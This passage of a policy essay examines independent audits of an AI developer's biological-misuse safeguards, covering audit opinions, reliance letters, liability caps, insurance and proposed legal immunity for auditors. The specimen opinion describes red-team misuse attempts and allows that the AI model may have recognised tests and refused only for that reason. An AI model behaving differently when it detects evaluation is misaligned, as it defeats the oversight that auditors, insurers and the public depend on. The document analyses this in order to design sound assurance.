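Brundage and colleagues recommend combining automatic checks of fast-changing parts, reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident, and occasional deep assessments of slower-moving matters such as management and safety culture. That seems sensible for D, but if the insurer or customer wants monthly assurance, somebody will have to pay for it.

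A should give readers different notices depending on whether an opinion was wrong from the start or has become outdated. Suppose that in February 2027 D finds a contractor platform on which the filter had been off since September. A's opinion on October was then false, whether or not A was careless, and A should withdraw it. If D instead retrained the filter in December, the opinion on October is still correct but no longer a good guide to the present. The notices should differ because an insurer that issued policies in November needs to know whether the evidence it used was wrong at the time.

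The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO, a federally licensed assessor, to produce a supplemental report within seven days when an earlier finding no longer holds. The IVO would also have a strong reason to do so, because it could lose its licence if an AI model it verified lacked adequate protection against catastrophic risk. One defence would be that the IVO had identified the weakness in its original or supplemental report and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out.

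Seven days is quick for an audit report but slow for an insurer that sells policies every day. METR's May review suggests another way to handle corrections. Anthropic planned to change its report after METR had reviewed it, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original to readers. It also promised another update if the public report changed in a way that affected its opinion. Keeping the original review public lets people see what they could have known when they made their decision.

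### A specimen opinion for Developer D

A's report on D could begin like this. All the findings are invented.

> **Independent auditor's report on Developer D's statement about its biological safeguards for version 4, October 2026**
>
> D states that from 1 to 31 October 2026 the safeguards in Annex 1 ran on all traffic to version 4 of its AI model, including traffic from contractors and staff. D also states that the methods in Annex 3 succeeded in getting the help listed in Annex 2 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts that month. We examined only this statement. We did not examine other versions, other kinds of misuse, the accuracy of medical or other answers, or the likelihood of a biological attack.

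The title includes the subject, version and month, so it gives a fair idea of the report even when quoted alone. The list of exclusions is for readers like the hospital, which might otherwise assume that A had looked at false medical information.

> D's management is responsible for the statement and the safeguards, and we are responsible for our opinion. We planned our work to obtain reasonable assurance. This was an AAL-1 audit on the scale of AI Assurance Levels, because we examined one system and relied on D's records for much of our evidence. D could not veto this report. It asked us to remove two details in Annex 3 from the public version, and neither affects our opinion.

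Here A gives both assurance scales, since neither would be enough by itself. It also copies METR's practice of telling readers whether redactions matter.

> D gave us a list of 14 routes to the AI model. We compared the list with D's network and billing records, found no other routes, and read the settings and logs for all 14. We also drew 3,000 attempts at random from the methods in Annex 3 and sent them through customer accounts that we did not identify to D. Two biologists graded the answers independently. None of the answers gave the help listed in Annex 2.

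With this summary, a technical reader can look for weak points, such as the possibility that D's billing records omit an internal platform that nobody pays to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI developers, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer did its own work from those that test its claims by other methods. A did some of each, checking D's logs and running its own attacks.

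> We qualify our opinion because the AI model may have recognised some of our attempts as tests and refused them for that reason. We disguised the attempts but could not rule this out. When we sent the same 3,000 attempts to the filter alone, it blocked 2,970. The other 30 failed only because the AI model refused them. If it would have answered all 30 for a real attacker, the true success rate could be as high as 1.4%. In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the matter described above, D's statement is fairly stated in all material respects.

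The 1.4% is the upper bound on the success rate, at 95% confidence, when 30 out of 3,000 attempts get through. It is 14 times the rate in D's claim, so A could not honestly give a clean opinion and mention test recognition only in the small print. A still has good evidence about the filter, and the 1.4% figure lets readers decide how much the uncertainty matters, so A can give an opinion on the success rate, though some auditors might think it should refuse. If the filter had blocked only 600 attempts, the possible success rate would have been above 80%, and a disclaimer on that part of the claim would have been better.

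> **Expiry.** Do not use this opinion as evidence about D's current safeguards after 31 January 2027. It expires earlier if D:
>
> - replaces or fine-tunes version 4, or releases its weights;
> - retrains the filter or changes its settings;
> - opens a new route to the AI model.
>
> It also expires if we or D learn of a method that regularly defeats the safeguards. D has agreed to tell us about any of these events within one day. We check the filter automatically every day and will publish the current status of this opinion at the address below. If we learn that the opinion was wrong when we signed it, we will withdraw it and explain why.
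>
> Auditor A, 20 November 2026

A full report would also include the criteria, a statement about A's independence, and terms on who may rely on the opinion. The status page is probably most useful to ordinary readers, who might find a copy of the report long after it has expired. D's customers may dislike an opinion that lapses whenever D improves its filter, and D might delay a worthwhile change to avoid a lapse. A can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short set of repeat tests that would let it renew the opinion within a few days.

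### Three faulty versions

Suppose A gives its report a better-sounding title:

> **Independent assurance report on the safety of Developer D's AI**
>
> We examined D's statement that its biological filter ran on all traffic to version 4 in October 2026.

Each sentence in the report may be true, but the title is much broader than the work A did. A reader can see this by checking the description of what A examined, which never mentions "safety", the most important word in the title. The hospital should also check that description for medical answers, its own concern, and will find nothing about them. D's marketing staff may quote only the title, so a reader who sees it in an advertisement should ask for the full report before drawing any conclusion.

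Another version has a suitable title but an opinion that is too strong:

> We made 3,000 attempts, and none succeeded. In our opinion, fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to misuse version 4 succeed.

A reader can check the number by dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts. That gives 1 in 1,000, and A would have needed about 30,000 clean attempts to support 1 in 10,000. The phrase "attempts to misuse" and the present tense are also warning signs, because A tested only the methods in Annex 3 and only in October. The missing qualification about test recognition is the hardest fault to notice because the reader has to know about the problem already. An insurer with no technical staff could ask A what could be true of the AI model that would make these results misleading.

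The last version contains no false statement about October:

> In our opinion, D's biological safeguards operated effectively.
>
> Auditor A, 20 November 2026

The only date in the report is the day A signed it, which doesn't show what period A examined. The report gives no version number, and a customer reading it in June 2027 couldn't learn from it that D had moved to version 5 and replaced the filter in January. A reader can test for this fault by imagining that D has completely changed its safeguards and looking for a sentence in the report that would no longer apply. This version of the report has none, so the customer would have to ask A whether the opinion still holds.

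## Deciding who may rely on the opinion and on what terms

Auditor A signed its opinion on Developer D's biological safeguards on 20 November 2026. D's five lenders, 1,000 of its business customers and an insurer want to rely on it, and the public can read a version of it. If A was careless, it will pay at most $25 million in total. A can and should offer each group different terms, because it can negotiate a letter with five lenders but not with 1,000 customers.

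| Terms | How they work | What speaks for them | Readers they suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The reader joins the audit contract, and A writes the report for it | The reader can ask for particular tests before the work starts | D's board, a regulator |
| Reliance letter | A accepts a duty to a named reader in a separate letter | Both sides know who can claim, for what and how much | The lenders, the insurer |
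| Click-through accession | The reader accepts A's standard terms online before opening the report | Each new reader costs almost nothing, and A knows who read which version and when | The customers |
| Information only | The reader sees the report with a notice that A owes it no duty | Anyone can learn what A found, and nobody's share of the cap shrinks | The public |
| Right given by statute | A law lets a class of people claim, whether or not they signed anything | It can protect people who could not have signed in advance | Bystanders |

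The lenders would have been better off as addressees, because they could have asked A to test image uploads as well as text. By late November the tests are over, so a letter is the best they can get.

An insurer with its own technical staff might prefer an agreed-upon procedures report to an opinion. *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, restricts such a report to the parties that agreed on the criteria. The insurer could choose attempts relevant to the businesses it covers, then decide for itself how the results should affect its prices.

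Click-through accession is the least familiar option in lending. Suppose a clinic's manager wants to read the report. A web form asks for the clinic's name and the decision it is making, shows A's terms and records the acceptance. If the manager enters "checking whether version 4 gives correct medical answers", the form should reject the request, because A did not examine that. The clinic gets a right it would otherwise probably lack, but it accepts a liability cap it could not negotiate. A court may be more willing to strike down such terms than those in a bank's letter.

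### What technology buyers get now

Software companies already show auditors' reports to large numbers of customers. In the United States, many of them use System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which accountants prepare under standards from the AICPA. A SOC 2 report covers controls over one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) describes two types. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

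Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* reproduces the standard paragraph in SOC 2 reports that restricts who may use them. The paragraph permits use by the company, customers who used the system during the period, business partners exposed to the system's risks, accountants for those customers and partners, prospective customers, and regulators. They must also know enough about the service, the controls and the limits of controls in general. According to Schellman, an auditing firm, a nondisclosure agreement may bind all these users.

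The restriction protects the company's secrets and keeps the report from untrained readers, who may misunderstand it. Because of that second risk, Journal of Accountancy tells accountants to agree with the company in advance on who the intended users are. Under a similar AICPA rule, auditors of financial statements must restrict the use of a written communication if its criteria suit only a limited number of informed users or are available only to the specified parties. A's full report would meet both conditions for restriction, since few customers could judge the attack methods in Annex 3 and the public cannot see them.

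A SOC 3 report, the version for everyone else, leaves out the detailed list of controls, and a company can post it on its website, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Linford & Co, another auditing firm, says companies typically use it to market to prospective customers who don't need the detail.

A SOC 2 type 2 report lets a buyer show more than a SOC 3 report does. Suppose a hospital's cloud provider loses patient records and the hospital's board asks the purchasing manager why she chose that provider. With a SOC 2 type 2 report, she can show that an accountant checked, say, 40 requests for access to the records and found that the provider had properly approved 39. A SOC 3 report would give her only the accountant's conclusion that the provider's controls were effective.

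Neither report promises the hospital any money. The SOC 2 paragraph makes the hospital an intended user, which may help it in states that follow section 552 of the Restatement, but it does not set out a duty of care or a cap on liability. A can copy the two-report system to decide who reads which report, but it needs separate terms to decide who can bring a claim.

### The AICPA and AIUC scheme

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The scheme is in a pilot phase and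 should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by 31 December could therefore use only the pilot.

According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which holds a certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but only if its holder keeps up the quarterly technical tests. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests on one of its own AI products, including tests for false answers, unsafe content and attempts to hijack the system with hidden instructions. But if 100 of those tests tried one kind of attack and none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on that attack's success rate would still be about 3%.

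The AIUC-1 standard would not replace A's work on biological weapons. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. On a literal reading, a company could meet this requirement by describing a filter in writing, which would not show a lender how often the filter fails.

The SOC 2 half of the scheme should carry the usual restriction to specified parties, while anyone can look up an AIUC-1 certificate in a registry run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026). A customer who wants to be able to recover money has to check the contracts behind both halves to see whether the accountant or the AIUC-1 auditor accepts a duty to customers, whether one liability cap covers both pieces of work, and who bears the loss if the agent changes between quarterly tests. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1,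 lists "uncertain liability" among the problems facing companies that adopt AI agents.

UL Solutions' AI safety certificate, a competing product, may be worth little in a lawsuit. The company's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) limit its liability to the fees and expenses its customer paid. If D paid $150,000 for such a certificate and that limit applied to all 1,000 of D's customers together, each would get $150. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks, but it becomes invalid if the holder changes the product without telling UL, so a hospital could be relying on an invalid certificate without knowing it.

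### A reliance letter from Auditor A

A could send the letter below to D's lenders and put the same text in the web form for customers. Clauses marked "Unchanged" could be taken from a bank's letter about a toll road, with only the names and dates changed.

> **Reliance on our opinion of 20 November 2026 about Developer D**
>
> 1. *Purpose (new).* You may rely on the opinion to decide whether to lend to D, or whether to buy or keep using version 4 of its AI model. We cover loss you suffer because a government suspends version 4, or D withdraws it, after its biological safeguards prove weaker than we reported. We do not cover loss from wrong answers, leaked data or falling sales.
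> 2. *Version (new).* You are relying on the report marked "lender" or "customer", whichever we sent you. It concerns version 4 with the safeguards in Annex 1, as they were in October 2026.
> 3. *Duty (unchanged).* We accept a duty to you to have prepared the opinion with reasonable care. You accept the limits in this letter.
> 4. *Cap (new).* We will pay at most $15 million to all lenders together and $10 million to all customers together, including interest and costs. If a group's proven losses exceed its limit, each member receives the same percentage of its loss. Money that one group does not need is available to the other.
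> 5. *Claims period (unchanged).* You must send us any claim in writing by 20 November 2028.
> 6. *Lapse (new).* The opinion expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if an event listed in it occurs. We will email you within one working day of learning of such an event. We are not liable for a decision you make after the opinion expires, unless it expired early and we had not yet warned you when a competent auditor would have.
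> 7. *Confidentiality (unchanged, except for the last sentence).* You may share the report only with your professional advisers and regulators, or as the law requires. You may not copy Annex 3 or share it with anyone.

The purpose clause matters more here than in project lending because it determines in advance whether an opinion about weapons also protects a hospital that loses access to version 4. Clause 1 covers the hospital's losses from a suspension but not from wrong medical answers. A could offer a narrower clause, but a lender would have no use for a letter that covered only harm from a biological attack.

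Clause 6 ends the right to rely on the opinion for new decisions but preserves claims over earlier ones. Suppose a hospital signs a three-year contract for version 4 in December, and in March a regulator suspends the AI model because of a flaw that A carelessly missed in October. The hospital can still claim, because it signed the contract while the opinion was in force.

The hardest question in clause 6 is who should bear the loss if D secretly retrains its filter. Under the letter, the reader bears it unless A should have noticed the change. A could not accept liability for every secret change at a reasonable price, but it promised daily checks, so it should pay if it failed to run them.

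### How to share $25 million

If only the five lenders had claims, they would each receive $5 million under the cap. If only the 1,000 customers had claims, they would each receive $25,000. When both groups claim, each claimant's share depends on the rule for sharing. Suppose each lender loses $10 million and each customer loses $100,000, so total losses are $150 million.

| Rule | Each lender gets | Each customer gets |
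|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with the lenders first | $10m for two, $5m for one, nothing for two | Nothing |
| First come, first served, with the customers first | Nothing | $100,000 for 250, nothing for 750 |
| Pro rata (everyone recovers the same percentage) | $1.67m | $16,667 |
| Separate caps of $15m for lenders and $10m for customers | $3m | $10,000 |

First come, first served lets A pay valid claims at once, but it favours readers who have lawyers ready. It could also make every reader sue at the first rumour of a fault, since a reader who waits for the facts might recover nothing.

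A pro rata rule treats each dollar of loss equally, but A cannot pay anyone in full until the claims period ends and A knows the total losses. One very large claim can also take nearly all the money. Suppose the insurer joins the same pool after paying out $1 billion on its policies. Total losses are now $1.15 billion, and everyone recovers about 2.2% of their loss. The insurer gets $21.7 million, each lender about $217,000 and each customer about $2,200.

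Separate caps prevent this, and they let a lender know its minimum share before it lends. If 500 more customers accept the terms, the lenders still have their $15 million. But money could sit unused in one pool while readers in the other have losses left uncovered, so clause 4 lets unused money move to the other pool. If the customers lost nothing, the lenders would then get up to $5 million each. The insurer needs a separate letter, with a sum that A either takes out of the $25 million or adds to it.

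D should not share in either pool. It is A's client and may have caused the problem, and its claim could take money from the readers the cap is meant to compensate.

A small clinic may be unable to recover even $10,000, because proving that A was careless would require an expert who charges more than that. A could agree that if a court finds it careless in one reader's case, it will not dispute that finding in the others. The clinic would then have to prove only that it relied on the opinion and how much it lost. Without such a term, many customers would do better to negotiate a right to a refund from D in the contract for the AI model.

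### Redacted reports and readers without expertise

Every bank in a toll road loan can see the whole audit report, but most of D's customers will see a redacted version. Suppose D removes the finding that 30 of A's 3,000 requests got past the filter. The rest of the report is accurate, but a customer would think that the filter had blocked every request. If A then accepts a duty to that customer, it could be liable for a report that D's redaction made misleading.

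A better method, modelled on the SOC 3 report, is for the auditor to write the shorter version itself. A can leave out the attack methods but keep the result about the filter, the reason for its qualification and the possible success rate of 1.4%. It should then accept a duty for the customer version as a complete document, so that nobody has to argue about what the customer would have thought if it had read the lenders' version.

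A shorter report still doesn't give a clinic the expertise to judge it. The web form could make the manager tick a box confirming that she understands AI testing, but this would protect A without informing her. The SOC 2 paragraph is more useful because it lets a customer's own accountants read the report. A could similarly let several clinics share a technical adviser who is allowed to read the fuller version.

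Expertise in reading reports may not be enough if the audit was poor. The AICPA says on its page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC compliance services. It says it will act against members if the auditors involved did not follow professional standards, had not enrolled in peer review or had no licence. The allegations are unproven, but a customer could hardly detect such failings from the report. Readers who cannot check the work have more reason than the banks to want the auditor to be liable for it, which is a good argument for offering customers a duty of care, even with capped liability.

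### Latecomers and regulators

In project lending, a bank that buys part of a loan can sign up to the original audit terms and can still examine the audited file. But suppose one of D's lenders sells its share of the loan in March 2027, after D has replaced version 4 with version 5. The buyer cannot sensibly rely on A's opinion, which has expired and concerns a different AI model.

But the seller may have a valid claim over its own decision to lend in December. The letter could let the seller transfer that claim with the loan. The buyer would take the seller's place in the lenders' pool, which would still have five shares. A customer who arrives in March has no earlier claim to take over, so the web form should stop accepting readers on the day the opinion expires. After that, the customer can read the old report for information or wait for a new one.

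A regulator that relies on A's opinion usually has no financial loss to claim, so it needs information more than a share of the cap. If A makes the regulator an addressee, the contract can promise it the unredacted report, a warning on the same day the lenders receive one, and answers to its questions about A's working papers. The regulator might also ask A to keep those papers for several years. D would have to agree to these disclosures unless a law requires them, because most of the information belongs to D. Being an addressee would not stop the regulator from using any powers it has to penalise A.

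### When readers take a summary for an endorsement

D will want to advertise the opinion, and certifiers already have rules against overstatement. UL Solutions does not let a company state or imply in advertising that UL endorses the product or guarantees any part of it. Its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) cover ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and add that certification does not guarantee that any specific AI system is safe. ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards* require companies that display the logo of one AI audit scheme to print a notice that it is "not an endorsement".

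Companies' announcements can give a very different impression. When its AI agents received an AIUC-1 certificate, Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, announced that this "validates" that the agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. A reader could easily take that as a promise about future behaviour. The same thing could happen to A's opinion if D's marketing staff wrote their own summary, so the audit contract should give them the only wording they may use:

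> In October 2026, Auditor A gave a qualified opinion on D's statement about its biological safeguards for version 4. The opinion expires on 31 January 2027. It is not an endorsement of D or its products.

The wording also needs a time limit. Sensiba's *Certification Marks, Logos, & Assurance Report Use Guidelines* let clients use accreditation logos for up to 15 months after the latest report or certification, but they can use certification marks only while the certification is active. A 15-month limit would be far too long for D, which could still be advertising A's opinion in February 2028, more than a year after it expired. D should have to remove the summary on the day the opinion lapses.

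If D breaks these rules, A should publish a correction on the opinion's status page. UL can withdraw a certificate when the holder misuses its mark, but A should not withdraw an accurate opinion for that reason. If it did, the lenders and customers would lose evidence they were entitled to use, even though they had nothing to do with D's advertisement.

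## Setting the auditor's exposure: cap, insurance or immunity

Under its $25 million cap, Auditor A would pay D's lenders and customers part of what they lose if a regulator suspends version 4, but almost none of the losses from a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, and $25 million is less than 2.5% of any such loss.

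The cap also leaves A with little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that careless auditing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but A's expected payment is only $25,000. If another $150,000 of testing a year would remove the extra risk, the testing would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost A six times what it saved A.

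Abolishing the cap would make little difference to this. The cap does not bind bystanders, but they cannot collect more than A's assets and insurance, which the table assumes total $50 million.

| Most that A can lose | A's expected yearly cost of carelessness | Is $150,000 of testing worth it for A? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (immunity) | $0 | No |
| $25 million (the cap) | $25,000 | No |
| $50 million (everything A has) | $50,000 | No |
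| $150 million | $150,000 | Break-even |
| $1 billion | $1 million | Yes |

A would need $1 billion to compensate everyone, but having $150 million at stake is enough for the testing to pay for itself. With $25 million at stake, the tests pay for themselves only if they reduce the yearly chance of a loss by at least 6 in 1,000. The cap may therefore be high enough to make A check for common failures, such as a filter left off, but it is too low to make A search thoroughly for rare ones.

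### Whether liability makes auditors more careful

The arithmetic assumes that auditors respond to expected damages. Researchers have tested this on company auditors by comparing places or periods with different rules.

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compares auditors' reports on financially distressed companies across American states, whose laws differ on which third parties can sue a careless auditor. Auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive where state law exposed them to more of these claims.

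Stricter liability may lead auditors to issue more warnings without making those warnings more informative. Suppose that 20 of 100 distressed companies will fail. An auditor might warn about 40 companies and catch 16 of the failures. Under stricter liability, it might warn about 60 and catch 18, adding two correct warnings and 18 false alarms. An auditor of AI developers could likewise qualify every opinion, and readers would soon ignore the qualifications.

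Section 11 of the Securities Act applies to audited accounts in a share offering but not to ordinary yearly accounts, so researchers can compare the same companies with and without it. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, found that accounts were more conservative and audit fees higher under Section 11's stricter liability. Companies also change when they go public, so the law may not explain all of the difference.

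Other researchers have studied what happens when auditors' liability falls. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, found that after the change auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt. But Lennox and Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, found no evidence that audit quality fell when British firms became limited liability partnerships. Becoming a limited liability partnership protected the partners' personal assets but left the firm's assets at risk, so the reduction in liability may have been too small to affect quality.

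Together, these studies suggest that liability makes auditors more cautious and more expensive. They are weaker evidence about audits meant to help prevent AI catastrophes, because companies fail every year and financial auditors see the consequences, while an AI safety auditor might work for decades without seeing a catastrophe.

### Legal caps, shared blame and compulsory insurance

A legislature can set a liability cap for all auditors instead of leaving them to negotiate caps with lenders. Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code limits what a company's auditor owes for careless work. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, a 2021 reform raised the limit for auditors of listed companies to €16 million per audit. The limit for an ordinary company is €1.5 million, or €12 million if the auditor was grossly negligent. Liability is unlimited for gross negligence in auditing a listed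 company and for intentional wrongdoing in any audit. Auditors cannot reduce their liability further by contract.

A legislature could usefully copy this scale for AI audits. An audit firm would know the most it could lose for an honest mistake, but would face a much larger claim if it skipped half its tests. But the parties to every large lawsuit would argue over whether the firm's carelessness was gross.

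In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 lets a company and its auditor set a cap by signing a liability limitation agreement, which covers one financial year and needs the shareholders' approval. If the cap is unfairly low, the court raises it to a fair amount, whereas it would strike out an unreasonable cap in an ordinary contract. The auditor therefore risks less by proposing a low cap. Few large listed companies have signed these agreements, partly because the American securities regulator regards such limits as a threat to an auditor's independence.

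A legislature can also adopt proportionate liability, which limits each wrongdoer's liability to its share of the blame, as some reliance letters already do for auditors. Suppose a court blames D for 60% of a $1 billion loss, the criminal for 35% and A for 5%. A would owe $50 million. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, the victims could demand the whole $1 billion from A if D were insolvent and the criminal had no money. Proportionate liability is fairer to A, but it leaves the victims to bear D's unpaid share. It also does not solve A's problem, since even 5% of the loss from a catastrophe would take everything A has.

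A legislature can instead require auditors to carry liability insurance. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, to take out "appropriate" cover unless their government takes on the liability. It sets no minimum sum and does not apply to the outside evaluators who test frontier AI models under the EU's Code of Practice. In the breast implant litigation, the EU's highest court held that a similar duty to insure did not give patients a claim, so compulsory insurance helps victims only if some other rule lets them sue. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, suggests that AI assurers should have to carry professional indemnity insurance once the market is mature enough to offer it.

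### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in July 2026, would remove most of the liability of independent verification organizations (IVOs). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Even if the FRONTIER Act lapses, its drafters may reuse its immunity clause, section 5(q), so the clause deserves a close look.

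Much of the clause comes from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects the makers and suppliers of vaccines and other medical products in an emergency. Under the Act, that protection starts only when the health secretary declares an emergency and specifies the disease, the period and the people covered. An IVO's protection would require no emergency and have no end date. It would cover every frontier AI model that the IVO assessed while it held a licence.

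The immunity covers all claims under federal or state law for loss "relating to" a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This seems to include contract claims, so a lender with a reliance letter from an IVO could have no claim after a catastrophe. The bill does not address whether an IVO can waive the immunity. A careful lender would ask for a waiver in the letter, but could not be sure that a court would enforce it.

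The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so claims for property damage are barred however badly the IVO behaved. If an IVO invented its test results and the AI model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO. Even in *Ultramares*, Judge Cardozo let third parties sue an auditor for fraud. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything material in its reports, but the bill's fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers, so the main penalty for the IVO would be losing its licence.

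The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, which requires all of the following:

- a deliberate act or omission meant to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowledge that it has no legal or factual justification;
- disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm will very probably outweigh the benefit.

The U.S. Code adds that this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness. An IVO that ran 100 tests and reported 1,000 would probably meet the first two conditions, but it could argue that it did not meet the third, because an attack was always unlikely.

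The injured person must prove both the misconduct and its effect by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". A careful auditor with power over release would have had a 72% chance of protecting the commuter poisoned at the railway station, which meets the usual standard but might not meet this one. Trial Magazine, which plaintiffs' lawyers publish, calls the burden of proof under the PREP Act "difficult to meet".

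An IVO that followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. Following the guidance would be a complete defence even if the guidance was weak. The PREP Act gives a similar defence to people who run vaccination programmes, but only if the authorities learn of relevant deaths and serious injuries within seven days of their discovery. Section 5(q) has no such condition. The bill's seven-day deadline for correcting an outdated finding would not make up for this, because it starts only when the IVO concludes that the finding no longer holds, and an IVO that ignored the warning signs might never conclude that.

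The clause also blocks discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, until the IVO has had a reasonable chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. The commuter would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing in detail before she could see the IVO's files. She would have the redacted report, but she could not get the rest through freedom-of-information law. In France, the women with PIP implants could use the results of a criminal investigation. Without something similar, or an employee who leaked documents, most claims against an IVO would probably be dismissed before discovery.

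Under the PREP Act, people who cannot sue may still be eligible for compensation if a protected product seriously injures them (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The FRONTIER Act has no compensation fund, and it does not require an IVO to carry insurance. The commuter could still sue D, because the immunity does not protect developers, but this would not help her if D were insolvent.

### Claims that the immunity would not stop

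The immunity depends on whether a catastrophic risk has materialised. On the most natural reading, it does not cover incidents below the bill's thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage). The table applies that reading to a careless but honest IVO.

| What happens | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| An attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes |
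| The same attack seriously injures 40 people | Probably not |
| The government suspends version 4 after an attack that injures 60, and a hospital loses access | Yes |
| The government suspends version 4 before any attack, and a hospital loses access | Probably not |
| The AI model gives one patient false medical information | No |

These results are hard to defend. An IVO would face ordinary negligence claims if its mistake injured 40 people and almost none if it injured 60, so its exposure would fall as the harm became catastrophic. The hospital's loss is the same whether the suspension comes before or after the attack, but the hospital could sue only if the suspension came before. In a borderline incident, the IVO's lawyers would have to argue that its mistake hurt more people than the victims claim.

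The yearly compliance auditor would get no immunity, because the bill describes it only as a "third party" and does not require it to hold a licence. If a developer's compliance auditor and its IVO both missed the same fault and a catastrophe followed, the victims would have good reason to sue the compliance auditor, even though it did the narrower job and was probably paid less.

A firm could try to avoid this by getting an IVO licence and doing both jobs. The immunity covers claims over any AI model that the firm assessed as an IVO, and the text doesn't clearly limit it to claims about the assessment. A specialist laboratory that tests biological safeguards for an IVO is less clearly protected. The bill makes subcontractors "stand in the place" of the IVO and gives them its duties, but does not expressly give them its immunity.

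### The case for immunity, and for something narrower

The argument for immunity is that without it nobody competent will apply for a licence. After a catastrophe, a jury would find it very hard to believe that an IVO had reasonably judged the AI model's benefits to outweigh its risk. An IVO could also pay only a small part of the loss, so victims lose little when the law protects it. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, would rely on the government's power to revoke licences and on competition between verifiers, rather than on liability.

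This is a good argument for limiting an IVO's liability but a poor one for abolishing it. A firm that fears ruin needs a known maximum, which a cap provides. A cap of $25 million would still leave victims some money to share and give auditors a financial reason to be careful. Honest auditors would not need immunity for fabricated test results to take on the work.

Brundage and colleagues also worry about recruitment, because auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers and may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside assessment is most valuable. They propose safe harbours that would protect auditors who test in good faith under disclosed rules, handle sensitive information properly and follow established best practice, but they reject blanket immunity. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions. Under section 5(q),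 by contrast, the injured person has to prove that the IVO acted wilfully.

One of their examples is a developer that sues its auditor because an honest but critical report reduced its sales or share price. Section 5(q) would not stop that lawsuit, since no catastrophe has occurred. An IVO could face a claim from the developer if its report was too harsh, but almost no claims from victims if it was too lenient. An IVO worried about being sued would therefore lean towards leniency, which is the opposite of what the bill is for. A developer can partly fix this without legislation by promising in the audit contract not to sue over good-faith findings. A should ask D for that promise before it starts testing.

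Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit covered. California's SB 813 could have opened one. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, the bill would have let developers earn a shield against tort claims by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed, but the essay expects similar proposals to return. (Connecticut's pilot is more modest, since certification there would help a company in court without fully protecting it.)

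Suppose D had won such a shield because a certifier carelessly passed its safeguards. The certifier's mistake would then bar the commuter's claim against D, the one most likely to succeed, and she would have to sue the certifier instead. If the certifier was also immune, as under section 5(q), nobody would pay her. The two laws could perhaps exist together, because the FRONTIER Act stops states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk audits, and a voluntary shield imposes none. A legislature that protects one party should at least make sure that the other remains liable and can pay.

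Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance could let a small auditor pay large claims, but insurers have been withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions this year. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own.

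CSIS reproduces a grid showing whether eight common types of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. Businesses can still get cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property caused by a faulty AI system, usually under product or general liability policies.

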